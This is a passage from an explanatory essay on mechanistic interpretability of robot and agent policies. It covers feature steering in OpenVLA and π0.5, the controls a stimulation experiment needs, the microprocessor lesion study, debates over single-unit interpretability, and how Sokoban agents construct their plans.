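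The value of selecting the right features is also uncertain. Letting the second policy edit all 30 activations directly gave a much worse formation error of 0.797, but that comparison changes both the coordinates and the number of values to control. Editing the same number of randomly chosen sparse features would test the selection itself.

### Steering robots that learned by imitation

Most recent work on sparse features in robots concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two widely used examples, OpenVLA and π0.5, learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. Their features may therefore reflect what human operators did, and findings about them may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

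MIND steered OpenVLA by holding one named feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while a simulated robot arm worked on an unfamiliar task. In 12 of 14 tests, the share of time steps on which the arm moved in the direction given by the feature's name rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding other features at the same multiple of their own maximum, or adding random vectors of equal length, never raised this share by more than 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the features can drive the arm, but only at a strength beyond their natural range, which can create unfamiliar internal states.

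With π0.5, driving features had the opposite effect to the one their names suggested. Driving the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of such movements from 36% to 6%. Driving a feature that tended to accompany movement along −x, chosen because it pointed along the gradient of the action, raised the share of +x movements to 100%. Directions that researchers fitted to the labels had the same problem, so the sparse autoencoder wasn't the cause. A feature can therefore reliably accompany a movement and still reduce it when driven, which makes it risky to choose the sign of a stimulus from a recording, as Policy Dissection does.

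Detecting failures requires only prediction, so a wrong sign doesn't matter. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a monitor that used the named features of π0.5 caught 99% of 77 simulated failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. Explaining the failures was much harder. For OpenVLA, a language model that read the record of named features identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, and a simple rule applied to the same record identified it in 16.

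In *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the timing of a stimulus mattered more than its exact strength. The method uses 24 runs of a task, labelled as successes or failures, to choose the sparse feature whose pattern of rises and falls best separates the two. It then changes that feature only when the feature's recent history is long enough to compare and resembles the failures. With π0.5, average success over nine simulated two-armed tasks rose from 69.0% to 77.7%. On a physical robot, it rose from 31.1% to 52.2%, over 90 trials per method.

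Adjusting the strength during a run added only about two percentage points over a fixed strength. In another set of eight tasks, the full method raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%, but steering without the two timing conditions reduced it to 22.4%. The evaluation used new runs, so the improvement doesn't come from testing on the 24 runs used to choose the feature. But searching many features with so few runs can easily turn up one that separates them by chance. Steering a random feature with the same timing rules would show how much the choice of feature matters.

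One direction per feature may also be too few. Gait phase, for example, lies on a circle, but a sparse feature can only vary along a straight line, so an autoencoder needs several features to cover the circle. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead gives each feature several coordinates and tests these features in models trained on demonstrations. In 60 trials, a robot was told to put one object in a basket, while an edit to the object's name was meant to redirect it to another. The robot put the second object in the basket in 93.3% of trials with these features and in 75.0% with ordinary sparse ones. In a walking robot, an experimenter could use such a feature to move the activity a quarter of the way around the gait cycle without changing the activity's magnitude.

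### Controls for a stimulation experiment

A random unit or direction needs the same treatment as the chosen one, including the same number of tuning attempts. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose strengths on one set of episodes and test them on another. If the chosen unit then turns the robot further than each of 99 random units, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

"Equal size" needs a definition, because activations in a ReLU network have an arbitrary scale. Experimenters can match the change in activation relative to each unit's normal variation, or match the immediate change in the action. The second comparison is stricter, because it tests whether the unit's particular pattern of effects across the joints matters and not just their overall size.

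Random directions are often a weak baseline in a large layer. The OpenVLA layer in the MIND tests has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. If only a few directions affect the arm, a random push of equal length will mostly lie outside them. Features that normally accompany other movements are a stronger baseline.

Experimenters should also vary the stimulus strength in small steps, from below the unit's natural range to above it, and plot the response. If a unit normally controls turning, driving it within its natural range should affect turning, and the effect should usually grow with the stimulus. An effect that appears only far above the natural maximum is weaker evidence that the unit normally controls turning. For three features in π0.5, the immediate change in the action was proportional to the stimulus. That result came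 from replay, so it doesn't show that the arm's movement would grow in proportion.

Driving a unit can also change other parts of the behaviour, so these need measuring too. The π0.5 feature that moved the arm along +x every time also reduced task success from 100% to zero. The drones' offset-only edits greatly reduced the velocity and formation errors but caused many more collisions. A unit for turning should affect speed, height and the risk of falling much less than random units that turn the robot equally far.

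Finally, the stimulus has to work from a range of starting postures. Li and colleagues' participants found that a stop command could tip the A1 over if it was pitching forward down a slope, and the virtual rodent's evoked spins also depended on its posture. For a walking robot, experimenters could apply the same stimulus at each of 24 gait phases, at several speeds and on several slopes. They could then report the success rate for each combination, since an average could hide that a unit always evokes the behaviour during stance but never during swing.

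## From a causal link to a mechanism

Holding seven recurrent units fixed made Rush and colleagues' robot fall after a sideways shove, so those units affect its recovery. What they do is still unknown, because the robot would fall whether they store the trunk's sideways speed, store the position of the right hind foot, or only keep the rest of the network in its normal range while other units control the recovery.

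To choose between these accounts, an investigator has to find which inputs change the units' activity, and through which weights and gates, then trace the effects of that activity to the torques. The accounts also predict different results for new experiments. If the seven units hold an estimate of sideways velocity, and the hind leg swings out in proportion to it, then doubling the velocity reading during a half-strength push should at first produce the swing normally seen in a full push. If the units track the foot's position instead, doubling the reading should barely change their activity until the foot moves.

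An account of the mechanism has to predict the effects of interventions and be much shorter than the list of weights, short enough for a person to reason with. Without the second requirement, a copy of the network would count as an explanation, because it predicts the effect of every intervention perfectly.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how close standard methods come to such an account by applying them to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari video game system used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their wiring accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and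 Pitfall) as three behaviours and recorded every transistor.

They knew what a good answer would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

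For the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, though one that only Donkey Kong needs could be mistaken for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call the finding of game-specific transistors "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

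They also treated each transistor as a neuron that spikes when it switches on, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors spiked much more at particular brightness levels. None of the five they present is directly related to the pixel's brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Such tuning can also miss a computation completely, as it does in a one-bit adder. The adder's sum output is 1 when exactly one of the two input bits is 1. If the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, the sum has zero correlation with either input, although together they determine it. The carry output, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, has a correlation of 0.58 with each. An investigator who looked at one input at a time would detect that the carry depends on the inputs but not that the sum does.

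Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components gave better results. Some components followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on these signals, but the components didn't show that it was carrying out instructions. Similarly, a gait rhythm in a walking policy doesn't show how the policy chooses its torques.

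Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it also linked two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

They blame these failures partly on the behaviour they recorded. A game uses many functions at once, and they simulated only its start-up, so some functions may never have been used. Making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation could have made the lesions more informative. Their methods also looked for linear relationships and could not represent parts within parts.

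One standard for understanding that they discuss is being able to replace a part with a synthetic one. This is easy to try in control agents. An investigator who thinks the seven units estimate sideways velocity could delete them, compute their outputs with a handwritten formula, and shove the robot again.

### Whether agents suit the tools better

Merel and colleagues, who took up the same question in their virtual rodent study, reply that neuroscientists developed these tools for brain-like systems, and that a trained network is more like a brain than a microprocessor is. This reply has some merit, because removing a transistor usually either did nothing or stopped every game, whereas damage to a trained network often has graded effects, which experimenters can use to rank its units. Stimulation also evoked recognisable behaviour in the rodent, such as spins.

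But in agents, too, these tools have mostly shown where to look rather than what the network computes. In the virtual rodent, they mostly recovered the division between reward and movement signals that the training method had built in, which resembles finding the clock in the processor. Silencing units disrupted a jump but didn't produce a rule for how the network times or aims one. Misleading tuning also appeared in agents, such as Norton's Pong network.

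Agents also pose a problem that the chip didn't. Jonas and Kording's simulation was too slow to play the games for long and had no working controls, so the chip's output never changed its input. A robot's output does change its input, and good control can then leave a cause uncorrelated with its effect.

A fairer test of Merel and colleagues' reply would use an agent whose mechanism is already known. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built known mechanisms into transformers, the kind of network behind language models, by translating hand-written algorithms into weights. A researcher could do the same with a balancing controller, then give the network to colleagues who don't know the algorithm and see whether their methods recover it.

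### From relevance to role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the steps between observing a network and explaining it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. An investigator first has to treat the choice of parts (units, directions or whole patterns of activity) as a hypothesis. The investigator then checks that the network uses the information found in those parts, since probes can recover information that has no effect on behaviour. Later steps establish the role of each part, how the roles connect, and what stays the same in other networks. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth between these steps, and they warn that every answer depends on how it was measured.

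Once a unit is known to have a causal effect, the next step is to identify its causal role. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed areas downstream, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did.

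A policy with fixed weights can't recover by learning, so an experimenter normally measures only the immediate effect of silencing a unit. Resuming training with the unit still silenced would be roughly equivalent to the permanent damage. If the robot walked normally again after a few updates, the rest of the network probably already had most of what was needed for walking.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects and what it should not affect. If the seven units estimate sideways velocity, they should respond soon after the reading changes and before the hip torque does. Changing the robot's turning rate should have little effect on them. If changes in every sensor reading affect the units equally, they do not estimate sideways velocity, even though silencing them still makes the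 robot fall.

The connections between parts need their own experiments. Before a planned movement, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of a mouse's brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was displaced but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

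The same experiment on a recurrent walking policy would be harder to interpret because sensor readings keep arriving and could restore the activity. Experimenters could silence both groups of units while replaying the recorded observations. If the activity still recovered, the sensor readings would be enough to explain the recovery.

Hu and colleagues don't apply their scheme to a network or set a threshold for when a mechanism counts as established. It is useful for identifying which step an experiment leaves out. Under this scheme, Rush and colleagues' silencing experiments establish relevance, and their gradient scores offer some clues about role.

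### Several mechanisms for the same data

Suppose a robot stiffens its spine when exactly one of its two front feet bears weight. Let a and b be 1 when the left and right foot are down and 0 otherwise. Two small networks could compute this. The "sum" network uses

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

and the "difference" network uses

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

| Left foot a | Right foot b | Sum network | Difference network |
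|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically in the first four rows, which are the only situations that a recording of real footsteps contains. An artificial reading of 0.5 for both feet distinguishes them, as does silencing the second unit in each. Without that unit, the sum network fails only when both feet are down, and the difference network fails only when the right foot alone is down.

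Redundancy makes the problem worse. A third network might contain both circuits, average their outputs and stiffen the spine whenever the average exceeds 0.4. Silencing either circuit would still leave an average of 0.5 when one foot is down, so the behaviour wouldn't change. An investigator searching for a small set of units that can produce the behaviour alone might find the sum circuit, while a colleague might find the difference circuit. Both circuits would pass every test of sufficiency on recorded footsteps, but each investigator's explanation would omit the other circuit.

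Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This ambiguity arises whether researchers start from the network's parts or from a list of candidate algorithms.

Sun and Toneva's experiment shows that behaviour may reveal little about which algorithm a network uses. Their transformers had to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list first and two that rely on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy couldn't identify which algorithm a network used.

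The internal activity was more informative. Sun and Toneva's congruity score measures whether a network's activity resembles another network's as closely as it resembles variants of itself. A score near 1 means the two are indistinguishable by this measure. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva also tested language models on the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

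Different solutions can still share a more abstract structure. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks on simple tasks, including remembering three bits. CKA scores separated the networks by architecture, but the networks often had the same arrangement of fixed points (states in which activity doesn't change) and the same transitions between them.

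These tasks almost require that structure. Three bits have eight combinations, so a network that remembers them needs eight stable states. A body can be controlled in more ways, and two virtual rodents trained from different seeds learned different ways of reaching the same orb. They are unlikely to share a detailed mechanism for a movement that only one of them makes.

Hu and colleagues therefore suggest looking for the level at which an explanation stays stable. They cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds found different individual features, but the features together covered a reproducible subspace. In walking robots, the equivalent might be that every network has a two-dimensional signal for gait phase, carried by different units in each network.

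### Are single units the right parts?

Researchers disagree about whether a mechanism can be described in terms of single units. Many turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought networks pack unrelated quantities into the same units, an idea known as superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the view he now rejects.

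Cammarata's best-known example is a unit in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The combination looked arbitrary, but he now describes the unit as a detector of V shapes, which also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He thinks units start responding to related patterns during training. For example, one language-model unit that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letter pair.

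He also blames the design of the early networks. Almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged. He estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

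The progress is real but hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as before-and-after figures, because the measurements are not comparable.

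Other studies support parts of the argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that single units are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and used gradients to trace circuits through these units. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that units in language models have short descriptions and predictable activity.

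Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates units and what those units add to a model's output. A unit added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, so even units with clear meanings may have to be studied in groups.

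Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less impressed. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still seem to him to mix meanings. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a unit does can't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a unit that detects pointed objects could contribute to something different when it fires together with another unit.

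*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* partly supports the complaint about definitions. It distinguishes several criteria for saying that a unit has a single meaning, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing one causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one criterion but not another. Shone and Dunlap found a unit whose output is consistent even though the situations that activate it have little in common. It adds the name "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns the writer of John's Gospel.

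Nanda's worry about completeness matters more for explaining a mechanism than the exact percentage of clean units does. Every transistor in the microprocessor has one simple, known job, yet Jonas and Kording couldn't recover the processor's organisation from its activity. Investigators would benefit from having clean units, but would still have to find out how those units work together.

All of this evidence comes from image and language models, and walking policies may differ. A word or a V shape is absent from most inputs, so a unit can specialise in it and otherwise stay inactive. A robot's tilt, speed and joint angles always have values, and good control often requires combining them. A unit that adds hip angle to hip velocity would compute one quantity, but it would look mixed if its activation were correlated with each variable separately. The Go1 policy also has only 896 hidden units,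 compared with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, so it may be less able to dedicate a unit to each quantity.

A direct test would compare how well two descriptions of the same policy, one based on individual units and the other on directions across many units, predict the effects of untried interventions. The better description could differ between layers, or between the rhythm of walking and the response to a push.

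### Agents that plan in Sokoban

Studies of agents that play Sokoban have come closest to finding a mechanism in a reinforcement-learning agent. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agents use a recurrent network that keeps a set of activations for every square and updates them several times before each move. They have no built-in model of the game or search algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more puzzles when they get extra updates before moving, which suggested that they plan.

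In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the plans. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The correct labels came from the agent's moves in the rest of the episode. The probes did much better than probes trained on the observation alone, so the network had computed information about the agent's future moves that a simple readout of the puzzle couldn't provide.

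The researchers then wrote plans into the network by adding the probes' directions to the activations at chosen squares. The agent tended to follow the new route even where a shorter one was available. The internal plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra updates. As the network updated its activations, routes grew from both the boxes and the targets, much like a search that works from both ends.

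These experiments show that the agent uses its plans, but not how the weights construct them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) investigates this construction by analysing the weights of a similar network. A channel in this network is a grid of activations with one value for each square. Some channels store future pushes, so a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

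The weights between these channels extend the plan. As a simplified example, suppose a box is in column 2 of a corridor and its target is in column 5. The right channel becomes active at column 2. A push to the right would move the box to column 3, so one set of weights copies the activity one square to the right, first to column 3 and then to column 4. Another set works backwards from the target. A box pushed right into column 5 must have come from column 4, so activity spreads from the target to column 4 and then to column 3, and the two chains meet.

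If a wall blocks the route, the network places negative values at the obstacle. The same weights carry these values back along the chain and cancel its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to backtracking in a search algorithm.

This account gives the inputs, the operation and the weights that perform it, and it makes predictions that could easily prove false. For example, removing the weights that copy "right" activity forwards should shorten plans that run right from a box but leave upward plans mostly intact. Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network, so the account is still incomplete.

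The Sokoban network was easier to explain than the Go1 policy, even though it has 1.29 million parameters, nearly seven times as many. It applies the same weights at every square, so explaining one small set of weights explains what happens across the whole grid. Each activation also belongs to a particular square, so a researcher can lay a channel over the puzzle and see the route. Hidden units in the Go1 policy have no location and don't share weights.

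Plans in the game are also easy to describe, because its moves are up, down, left and right. A plan is a list of labels on squares, and computer scientists already had names for ways of finding one. A walking policy sets continuous joint targets, and there may be no single point at which a step is determined. Control engineering offers some candidate mechanisms, such as a unit that adds up errors or a model that computes torques from a desired movement, but a trained network might combine them.

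Finally, nothing in Sokoban moves until the agent does, so researchers can watch a plan form over several updates and edit it before the agent acts. A walking robot keeps moving while its network computes, and each action changes the next observation. Recovery from a shove may be the best behaviour to try a similar analysis on, because it starts at a known moment and the robot has to choose which leg to move.
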